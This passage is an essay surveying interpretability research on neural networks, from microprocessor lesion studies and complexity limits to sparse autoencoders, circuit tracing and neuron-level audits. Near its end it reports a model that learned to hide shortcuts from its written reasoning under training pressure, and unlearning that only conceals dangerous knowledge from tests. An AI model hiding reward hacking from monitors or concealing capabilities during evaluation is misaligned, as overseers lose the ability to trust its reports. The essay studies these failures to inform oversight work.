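In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. A nearly identical chip ran an early Atari games console. Another team had stripped the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. The simulation built from this map was accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, with a complete record of what every transistor did, and treated the three games as the behaviours of an animal.

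They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because engineering students learn it. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The unit that adds them is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether the processor could still draw the first picture of each of three games. For 1,560 transistors, the damage stopped all three games, and for about as many it made no difference. Damage to any of another 186 stopped just one game. These 186 carry out simple operations that one game needs at the start and the others don't. It would be wrong to conclude that some of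 them are specific to Donkey Kong, because the chip is older than that game.

Neuroscientists also look for neurons that fire more in response to some feature of the world, such as a bright light. Jonas and Kording counted each of a transistor's switches from off to on as firing. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. Jonas and Kording show five examples, none of which has any direct part in setting the brightness. The pattern probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

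When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over whole regions of the chip, they saw rhythms much like brain waves, which were by-products of the computation. They then tested statistically whether the past of one region's signal helped predict another's. From this they correctly inferred that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that collects results. When the chip was running the game Pitfall, however, the test showed no influence in the opposite direction, although there is one.

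Finally, they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six signals. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real and important, but someone who discovered them would still not know how the processor adds two numbers.

### Would better questions have helped?

Jonas and Kording conclude only that neuroscientists' usual approach would not lead them to understand a processor. They think cleaner experiments, better theories and better analysis would all have helped. All three games use many of the processor's functions at once, so it is hard to tell what a transistor does from the effects of damaging it. Suppose the experimenters had instead made the processor only add. A damaged chip that answers 3 to 2 + 1 but 2 to 3 + 1 has lost the signal that carries a digit to the next column, since in binary only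 the second sum needs a carry. A few more sums would show which column was at fault.

This reply is convincing for the processor, and because people do understand the chip, the experiment cannot directly support the limit view. But whoever designs the adding experiment must already know that the machine works with binary numbers and probably contains adders. Engineers know this because people designed processors that way, but nobody designed the brain. Jonas and Kording concede that if the brain has no simple organisation, guessing at models and testing them may never lead to the right one.

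The comparison has other weaknesses. The chip has one type of transistor and no randomness, while a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, so the chip should be easier to analyse. But Jonas and Kording accept that the regions of a large brain are in many ways more specialised than those of the chip, which could make damage to a brain more informative. The experiment therefore shows that these methods can produce plausible but misleading results, and that researchers may not notice unless they know the right answer from another source. It does not show that the methods fail on brains. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on single cells, draws a similar lesson for biologists, who have detailed measurements of which genes are active but often cannot say how the genes control one another.

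### Searching for an explanation

Researchers who know exactly what they are looking for may still have to search for it. Suppose they want the smallest group of parts that can reproduce some behaviour of a network with 72 parts. There are 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, possible groups, so a computer that tested a million groups a second would need about 150 million years to test them all.

Cleverer methods can avoid testing every possibility, as they do with Ashby's boxes, but for some problems no method seems to avoid the explosion in every case. Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³ for a problem of size n. A method whose running time doubles with each extra part is not fast. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such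 as fitting lessons into a school timetable. Most computer scientists believe no NP-hard problem has a fast method, though nobody has proved it.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this theory to test the common belief that some models are easier to explain than others. They imagine a journal that uses software to accept or reject papers. Someone whose paper was rejected might ask for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. They might also ask for a *sufficient reason*, a set of facts, such as the paper having more than ten pages and very small type, that settles the decision whatever else the paper contains. Or they might ask what share of papers with certain features the software accepts.

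They compared three kinds of model. A decision diagram is a series of yes-or-no questions with a branch for each answer. A perceptron adds up points and accepts a paper if the total reaches a threshold. A multilayer network is a neural network with extra layers of neurons between the input and the output. In the table, "hard" means that a fast method would overturn the standard belief that NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly.

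| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| How many papers with these features get in? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

A small example shows why reasons for a perceptron's decisions are easy to find. Suppose the perceptron gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for four merits and accepts any paper with at least 5 points. A paper with all four merits scores 10. The merits worth 4 and 3 points are a sufficient reason to accept it, since together they total 7 points, and no single merit would be enough. A program can find this reason by sorting the merits by their points.

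In a multilayer network, a merit may help a paper only when another is absent, so the merits have no fixed ranking. Even checking a proposed reason is hard, because someone may have to test every combination of the other facts to see whether any would change the network's decision. With 30 other yes-or-no facts, there are about a billion combinations.

These results agree with the common belief that neural networks are harder to explain than simpler models, but they give no single ranking of the simpler ones. Decision diagrams are better for one question and perceptrons for another, as the degree view would predict. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure captures what people mean by interpretability. A method that is fast for a computer may also be of little use to a reader. For example, a program can quickly check a sufficient reason against a diagram with a million branches,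 but nobody could understand the whole diagram.

### Searching inside the network

The questions above concern a model's inputs. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask similar questions about the model's internal parts. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. They often look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that they propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. A circuit is *sufficient* if it gives the same output as the whole network when it runs on its own.

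Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find a sufficient circuit of at most a given size, even for a single input. The problem remains hard in networks with few layers. They also show that, under the standard assumptions of the field, for many problems of this kind no fast method can reliably come close to the best answer or be right in nearly all cases.

Their proofs assume that the searcher can see and change everything in the network. An earlier article, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, makes this point to cognitive scientists who expect such access to be a shortcut to theories of the mind. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) reaches a similar result for simplified models of biological networks. Ashby's students failed for a different reason: they could not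 look inside the box, and would have finished quickly if they could have.

One reply is that these are worst-case results. If the standard belief is right, NP-hardness means that no method is fast on every network, but the networks people care about might be among the easy ones. Proofs of this kind typically translate a hard puzzle into the new problem, so that anyone who could always find the smallest circuit could also solve the puzzle. People are unlikely to train a network deliberately to encode such puzzles, and they solve many large timetabling problems every day although timetabling is NP-hard.

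Adolfi and colleagues answer that researchers know too little about trained networks to assume that they are easy to search. They add that existing search programs often give conflicting results and often find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. These failures are weak evidence that the problem is hard, since poor programs would fail in the same ways on an easy one. The theorems rule out a method that works quickly on all networks, but experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks are hard to search.

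### Changing the question

An easier goal is to find a sufficient circuit that contains at least one part it can't do without, and Adolfi and colleagues describe a fast way to do this. Their algorithm puts the parts in order and removes the first half. If the remaining parts still work, it removes more, and if they don't, it puts some back. Each test halves the range in which the breaking point must lie, so 20 tests are enough for a network with a million neurons. The result is a working circuit and a neuron whose removal breaks it. An engineer can disable the circuit by removing that neuron, but the circuit may also contain thousands of neurons that do nothing useful.

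Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) show in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that a question about a whole population is sometimes easier to answer than the same question about one person. Suppose a bank refuses only people who have debts and no job, and that all four combinations of debts and jobs are equally common. One applicant has debts and a job, and so gets a loan. If we know nothing about this applicant, the chance of a loan is 75 per cent. Learning about the debts lowers it to 50 per cent, and then learning about the job raises it to 100 per cent. Because an extra fact can make the outcome less certain, a program cannot find the best short reason for a decision simply by discarding facts one at a time.

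We can also measure how often the bank gives the same answer to two random applicants who agree on the facts we know. With no facts, they get the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. If they agree about debts, this rises to 75 per cent, and if they also agree about jobs, to 100 per cent. Bassan and colleagues prove that an extra fact never lowers such an average. A program can therefore start with all the facts and drop each one that isn't needed. This is fast even for neural networks when the average is measured over a fixed set of examples, but the corresponding problem for one person remains NP-hard. The average may be enough for a regulator, but a refused applicant wants to know the reason for their own refusal.

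### Circuits that come with a proof

Programs that search for circuits usually test each candidate on a sample of inputs. A circuit may pass these tests but fail on a slightly altered image. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) check circuits by proof instead of by sampling.

Their program starts with the whole network and tries to remove one part at a time by replacing its activation with zero. Before each removal, it runs the original and reduced networks on the same inputs. A second program, the verifier, calculates how far apart their outputs could be for three chosen images and every slightly altered version of them. The first program removes the part only if the verifier can prove that the difference always stays within a set tolerance.

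Hadad and colleagues tried this on three networks that classify images and one that helps steer an aircraft along a runway. For the comparison in the table, they also searched for circuits by testing samples, then checked how many of those circuits stayed within the tolerance for all the slightly altered images.

| Images | Parts in the network | Average circuit found by sampling | Share that held for all altered images | Average circuit with a proof | Average time for the proof |
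|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runways | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The circuits with a proof all held, as the proof guaranteed, and were only slightly larger than the others. Most circuits that had passed the ordinary tests did not hold. So a circuit's success on sample images was a poor guide to how it would behave on images that a person could hardly tell apart from them.

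The size of the circuits depends heavily on how much the images may change. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel in the handwritten digits change by five times as much, the average circuit grew from 16 of the network's 31 neurons to 29. A circuit that contains nearly the whole network explains very little. This is the conflict between short and faithful explanations again, in a network small enough that we can measure the conflict.

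Removing one part at a time can also leave a circuit larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

- A copies x₂.
- B and C both copy x₁.
- D and E are both 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and 0 if they match.
- F is always 0.

The network's output is 1 if an odd number of parts are 1. B and C cancel out, as do D and E, so the output always equals x₂. Suppose a search has reached the circuit of A, B and C. Removing any one of these parts makes the output wrong, so the search stops. But removing B and C together would leave A, which produces the correct output on its own.

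To find out how far a circuit is from the smallest possible one, Hadad and colleagues look for small groups of parts whose removal breaks the network. When their proof covers a suitable range of values for the removed parts, every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each group. A faithful circuit therefore can't be smaller than the smallest set that includes a part from every group. Finding that set is NP-hard, but existing software often does it quickly. Some of the circuits from the simple search were exactly that size, so the researchers knew that these were the smallest possible for the small networks they studied, even though the problem is hard in the worst case.

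It is unclear how far this success will extend. The verifier's task is NP-hard too, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle the most advanced models. Their network for handwritten digits has 10,479 adjustable numbers, while the model Moonshot AI released in November 2026 has about 2.8 trillion. Better verifiers would help, but a proof for three images and their close neighbours doesn't cover a fourth image. The proof also shows which neurons are enough, but not what any of them represents.

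### Several explanations of the same network

In the toy network, A alone always gives the right output. B and D together do too. B is x₁, and D shows whether x₂ differs from x₁, so combining them gives x₂. Neither B nor D is enough alone. A researcher who found A might report that the network copies its second input. Another who found B and D might report that it compares the inputs and uses the result to correct the first. Both circuits match the network on every input, and they have no part in common.

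Ashby's isomorphic machines are indistinguishable only while their covers are on, but trained networks can remain ambiguous even when every part is visible. In experiments on networks small enough for an exhaustive search, several different circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations.

The same logic gate can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose a gate outputs a high voltage when both its inputs are high, and a low voltage otherwise. If high means "true", the gate calculates "and", because its output is true only when both inputs are true. If low means "true", it calculates "or", because its output is true whenever at least one input is. The voltages do not determine which interpretation is correct. A processor's designers chose one, but nobody chose one for a trained network.

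Researchers can try to settle such questions by transplanting activations. To test a claim that a group of neurons records whether two inputs differ, they run the network once on inputs that differ and once on inputs that match. They copy the group's activations from the first run into the second and check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. This is a much stricter test than comparing outputs alone. Yet in the same experiments, several algorithms passed every test on the same network, and one algorithm could pass at more than one location in the network.

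### Features that change with the random seed

Larger networks raise a similar problem. Researchers often study them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. They hope each feature will stand for one recognisable thing, such as a river bank. A sparse autoencoder starts training from random numbers, and a *seed* determines which ones.

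In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that often fewer than half the features stay the same when researchers change the seed but keep the data and the network under study the same. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. Broad groups of related features may also be more stable than the individual features in them.

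An example shows how this can happen. Suppose two neurons have activations (2, 1), and the list contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activations could be twice the first feature plus the second, or the first feature plus the third. Both descriptions are exact and use two features. If the list contained only (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, there would be just one description. Real networks probably have many features that overlap, as (1, 0) and (1, 1) do.

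Barez and colleagues describe recent work in which researchers retrain a language model together with its autoencoder and push the features towards right angles to one another, so that each activation has only one description. This reduces the ambiguity by changing the network, much as San Pedro's physicist made the pendulum easier to follow by changing the equation. For ordinary networks, Barez and colleagues advise treating a set of features as one valid approximation among several and testing the effect of removing or activating a feature.

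The level of detail is also partly a matter of choice. With a longer list, a single feature for "bank" may split into one for river banks and one for investment banks. But some differences are errors. A feature that seems to respond to words beginning with S may fail to respond to "short" because a separate feature for that word responds instead. Anyone relying on the first feature to detect such words would miss some.

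### A limit, or a choice of description?

People can give a distance in miles or kilometres, and having two correct answers doesn't make the distance unknowable. Reading the logic gate as "and" or as "or" is similar, because each reading translates exactly into the other and both imply the same result in every experiment.

The two circuits in the toy network name different parts, so neither can be translated into the other. But anyone who knows the six parts and the rule for combining them can predict the effect of any damage. If any one of A, B, C, D or E fails and gives 0, the output is sometimes wrong, so the intact network depends on all five. A alone is enough to produce the output, and so are B and D together. There is no further fact about which of them *really* produces it, just as there is no true division of the extra degree of warming between the clouds and the ocean. The researchers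 disagree only if each claims to have found the only mechanism.

Some rival explanations do differ on the facts, such as whether the melanoma network relies on irregular borders or on rulers. Both may match its answers on the original test photographs, but the developer can decide between them with a better test, by painting out the rulers and checking whether the answers change. Opacity would be a real limit on knowledge only if rival explanations differed on something people care about and no feasible test could decide between them. Nobody has shown that this is usual in neural networks, though it is possible because large networks are hard to search.

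How much the ambiguity matters depends on the task. One circuit is enough to predict the toy network's output. But an engineer who wants to make sure that no remaining group of parts could do the job needs to know about all the circuits, because removing only the first one found would leave others that still work. The engineer has to remove A and either both B and C or both D and E. Similarly, a researcher who doesn't find a rare, dangerous feature in one list of features cannot conclude that the network lacks it, because rare features are the most likely to change with the seed.

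## How far neural networks have been opened so far

Mechanistic interpretability is a practical test of the degree view. If that view is right, better methods should raise scores on the same measure for the same network, and people should be able to do things they couldn't before, such as finding a hidden fault. If the limit view is right, progress will stall, leaving an important unexplained remainder that no new method reduces. If the reliability view covers everything people need in practice, looking inside a network should add little to what tests of its behaviour already show.

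### Rewriting activations as features

Researchers first hoped that each neuron would represent one thing, and some neurons seemed to. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 that found neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Other neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, appeared to respond to several unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an early network for recognising objects, one neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

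The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so there is no advantage at that size, but 1,000 neurons form almost 500,000 pairs.

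A sparse autoencoder is a tool for recovering such combinations. If x is the list of activations in one layer, the autoencoder calculates

f = ReLU(Ex + b)
x̂ = Df + c

Here f lists the strength of each feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of D, which engineers hold at a fixed length, is what one feature adds to x̂, the rebuilt activations. Training adjusts E, b, D and c over a huge number of examples to make this sum as small as possible:

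‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy x perfectly by using thousands of features at once, which would explain nothing. A very large penalty would switch every feature off.

Researchers then name a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active, and they can test the name by changing the feature's strength. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that when Anthropic boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its language model Claude, the model mentioned the bridge no matter how irrelevant it was.

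*Variance explained* measures how well the features reproduce the activations. Suppose a neuron's activations on four words are 1, 3, 5 and 7. Their average is 4, and their squared distances from that average add up to 20. If the autoencoder rebuilds them as 1, 3, 6 and 6, the squared errors add up to 2, so the autoencoder explains 1 − 2/20, or 90 per cent, of the variance.

The missing 10 per cent may still greatly affect what the network does, so researchers also measure *faithfulness*, or whether an explanation matches what the network does. One way is to put the rebuilt activations back into the network and see how much its loss (its prediction error) rises. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built an autoencoder with 16 million features for the language model GPT-4. With the rebuilt activations, GPT-4 did only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

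On several common measures, autoencoders also score about as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones, so good scores don't prove that the features reflect anything the network has learned. One possible reason is that text has a structure of its own, which even a random network largely preserves.

According to Astral Codex Ten, much of the early optimism had gone by 2024 and 2025. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. Different teams got different maps of the same model, as expected when features change with the random seed. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

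### Following one answer through the network

A list of features doesn't show how the network gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on this problem, *Circuit Tracing* by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Jack Lindsey and colleagues.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons then process it. Anthropic's method has four steps:

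1. Train a second network to do the neurons' work with sparse features. It takes in what the neurons in each layer receive and predicts what the neurons in that layer and later ones will put out. The original model with its neurons swapped for these features is the *replacement model*.
2. Run the original model on one prompt. Copy its attention patterns into the replacement model, and add a correction wherever the features give the wrong numbers. The replacement now gives exactly the original's answer to that prompt.
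3. Calculate how much each active feature directly adds to each later one. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up. A feature with a strength of 2 and a link of weight 0.5 contributes 1.
4. Remove the weak features and links, group features with similar meanings, and draw the rest as a diagram from the prompt to the answer.

The diagram is called an *attribution graph*. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the step through Texas was real. Someone who saw only the answer "Austin" could not have ruled out that the model had memorised it.

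In another test, the researchers gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it" and found that features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began. They had expected Claude to look for a rhyme when it reached the end of that line, according to TIME.

The examples above are successful cases. Without the corrections in the second step, the largest replacement model for a small research model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues, who studied a version of Claude in public use, found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding a graph took them hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a successful graph showed only part of the computation.

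The corrections also make the exact match in the second step less impressive than it sounds. If 40 per cent of what reaches the answer comes from corrections, then 40 per cent of the computation is unexplained, even though the replacement gives the right output. And because the researchers copied the attention patterns, the graph can't show why the model fetched information from one word rather than another.

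The figure of "about a quarter" is the researchers' own judgement about prompts they chose, so it is hard to compare with a later figure. Much of what was missing was lost because of the replacement model, which other researchers could improve or do without, so the figure isn't evidence of a permanent limit.

### Networks built to be read

Engineers can also train a network to be easier to read from the start. In November 2025, Gao and another group of colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most of a language model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

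They then gave the models simple tasks and removed every part that a task did not need. One task was to close a piece of text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. In the remaining circuit, which a person can follow in a minute, one neuron detected a quotation mark, another recorded its kind, and attention copied the kind to the end of the text. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those for the same tasks in ordinary models with a similar loss.

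A weight-sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability. Larger models gave a better trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Moonshot AI's model has 2.8 trillion weights, more than 50,000 times as many as 50 million.

San Pedro described the same trade-off for the pendulum, but here much more has to be given up. Few companies would pay a hundred times as much for a chatbot of the same quality, though the extra expense might be acceptable for a small controller in a medical device.

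### A return to single neurons

Nick Cammarata, who helped discover the neuron for cats and cars, thinks the field gave up on neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, he blames the confusion mostly on poor tools and badly designed networks. The neuron turns out to respond to V shapes, which cats and cars have in common.

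The essay's main figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model that anyone can download. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two directions, or *poles*, separately. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure.

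The figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent come from different models and different criteria, so thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, denies that the rise is like for like. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 307,200 neurons. Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with newer tools and found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons, with a sampling error of only about four percentage points either way. The criterion still changed, so some of the rise may come from a more generous definition of success.

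That definition is the weak point. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only the strongest activations gives it one meaning, while counting them all may give it three. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on such choices. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and does not think the essay significantly changes the overall picture.

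Some of the essay's other evidence depends less on counting. When Cammarata first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata then retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary improvements to its design, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Other engineers had introduced these improvements to help deep networks learn. Unlike weight-sparse training, they made the network more readable without making it less capable.

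The essay also bears on Humphreys's worry that networks use features that match no human concept. One neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. These also contained "pr" words once the addresses were decoded and the Bengali was translated. Another neuron tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. No English word means this, but the description is easy to understand. Such cases show that people can mistake an unfamiliar concept, or a gap in their own knowledge, for something beyond human understanding, though they don't prove that every feature is learnable.

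### What the neurons add

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic in November by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in the model Llama 3.1 is active for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, so the neuron seems to have two jobs when researchers study only its inputs. Its effect on the output suggests one job, because it contributes "John" in both cases.

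In at most about 1 per cent of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Humphreys had described such representations as both distributed and implicit, but in these tests people could read them even though they were distributed.

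If neurons are readable, researchers may not need a second network to stand in for the model they are studying. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a model's computation as sparsely with neurons as with the features of an autoencoder. They built a method to trace circuits directly through the neurons, which avoids the errors that a replacement model introduces.

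In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supplied the measurements to accompany Cammarata's essay. They studied a model that divides many of its neurons into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen groups to zero, the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. If the loss started at 2, this rise means the model gave the correct next token about 6 per cent less probability on average.

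All of that came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Within each of four families, larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the *number* needed for each token went up:

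| Family | Number of weights | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person looking at one neuron a second would need more than three days to go through the 286,000 neurons behind a single token. Understanding a neuron is a different task from understanding an answer, so the first may be easier in larger networks while the second is harder.

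### Handing the reading to machines

Researchers can't study hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand, so they use AI systems to do it, a method called *automated interpretability*. In OpenAI's 2023 project, a language model read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of the neuron. A model then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the actual activations.

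The systems of 2026 also run experiments. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents study each neuron and write a description, then tested the descriptions. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Finally, the agents could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

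A vague description is unlikely to pass the last test. The first test is easier than it looks, because false alarms are common when the target is rare, as they were with Wu and Zhang's network. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, a model with 95 per cent accuracy would pick out about 50 wrong passages for every right one. So the description is good enough to recognise what a neuron responds to, but not to find the rare passages that activate it.

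Automation again raises the question of who has the knowledge, which came up earlier with the suggestion that a scientist and a computer could form a single knower. If agents describe a million neurons and nobody reads the descriptions, no person understands the network any better. But one person could read them all in almost a year, at ten seconds each for eight hours a day, and people can test any description on new text without trusting the agent that wrote it.

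Even with a short description of every neuron, researchers would have to work out how the neurons act together. Barez and colleagues warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence, and such descriptions could easily do that.

### Understand everything, or enough for the job?

Researchers disagree about the goal of this work. Some pursue what Barez and colleagues call *ambitious* interpretability, which aims to understand a network's mechanisms completely. Others pursue *pragmatic* interpretability, starting from a particular task, such as detecting harmful requests, and judging a method by how well it does that task.

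Cammarata has returned to the ambitious goal of understanding whole networks. In an essay quoted by thezvi, Cammarata argues that this may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, because each part understood narrows down the possibilities for the others, as in a jigsaw puzzle. Cammarata adds that "deception" may be too crude a category to look for, since the mechanisms behind deceptive behaviour may divide up in ways that people would notice only after mapping what surrounds them.

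Suzuki and Wang's theorem implies that a complete account of a very complex network can't be short. That is less of an obstacle to the ambitious programme than it seems, because people could use a long account as they use an atlas, without reading all of it. They would need to be able to find the relevant part and trust that it is accurate.

Pragmatists cite the results of methods that aimed at general understanding, such as sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Nanda's team reported that these had done worse than *linear probes* at detecting harmful intent, and decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders. Linear probes are among the simplest methods available. Researchers record a model's activations while it processes, say, many passages about cats, and average them. In a model with three neurons, the average might be (0.8, 0, 0.35). They then check how closely the activations for a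 new passage point in the same direction. This detects passages about cats without explaining how the model represents cats.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons on practical tasks. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So people who have labelled examples and only want to detect harmful text still have little reason to look at neurons.

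Shone and Dunlap's results on *unlearning* make a better case for looking inside. Developers use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, for example about cyberattacks. If the model then fails an exam on the subject, a tester who sees only its answers may conclude that the knowledge is gone. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap examined seemed only to hide it, and looking at the neurons helped show how. A model that still has the knowledge may give the same answers during a test as one that has lost it, but it could later start giving dangerous answers again.

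The main question is whether people can name the relevant tasks in advance. A pragmatist can measure success at detecting a known danger, but not one that nobody has thought of. This is the best reason to want a complete map, yet Nanda doubts that anyone can guarantee one. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is deliberately absurd, but the problem of combinations is serious. A million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, and a correct description of each neuron doesn't reveal which pairs matter.

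Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, once acknowledged that a large part of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. If so, researchers could map everything observable without knowing how much was missing.

### Transparency can also fall

Since 2024, many language models have written out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that companies introduced this to make the models more capable, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one pass through its layers. The steps also happened to make the models easier to supervise, since people can read them.

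Developers can lose this advantage by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

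The training had rewarded the model for reasoning that looked free of shortcuts. Any measure of transparency that developers train on could fail in the same way, including measures of a network's neurons. A test that researchers keep out of training is safer, although the model could still change in ways the test doesn't cover.

Developers can also give up readable steps on purpose. In a design called recurrence, the model sends the numbers from its last layer back to the first instead of turning them into words. Converting the numbers to words loses much of the information in them, so skipping that step may make a model more capable. Astral Codex Ten reports that the technique, once science fiction, is now in use. If it spreads, people will have to rely on interpretability to recover reasoning that they can now read.

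### Which view does the record favour?

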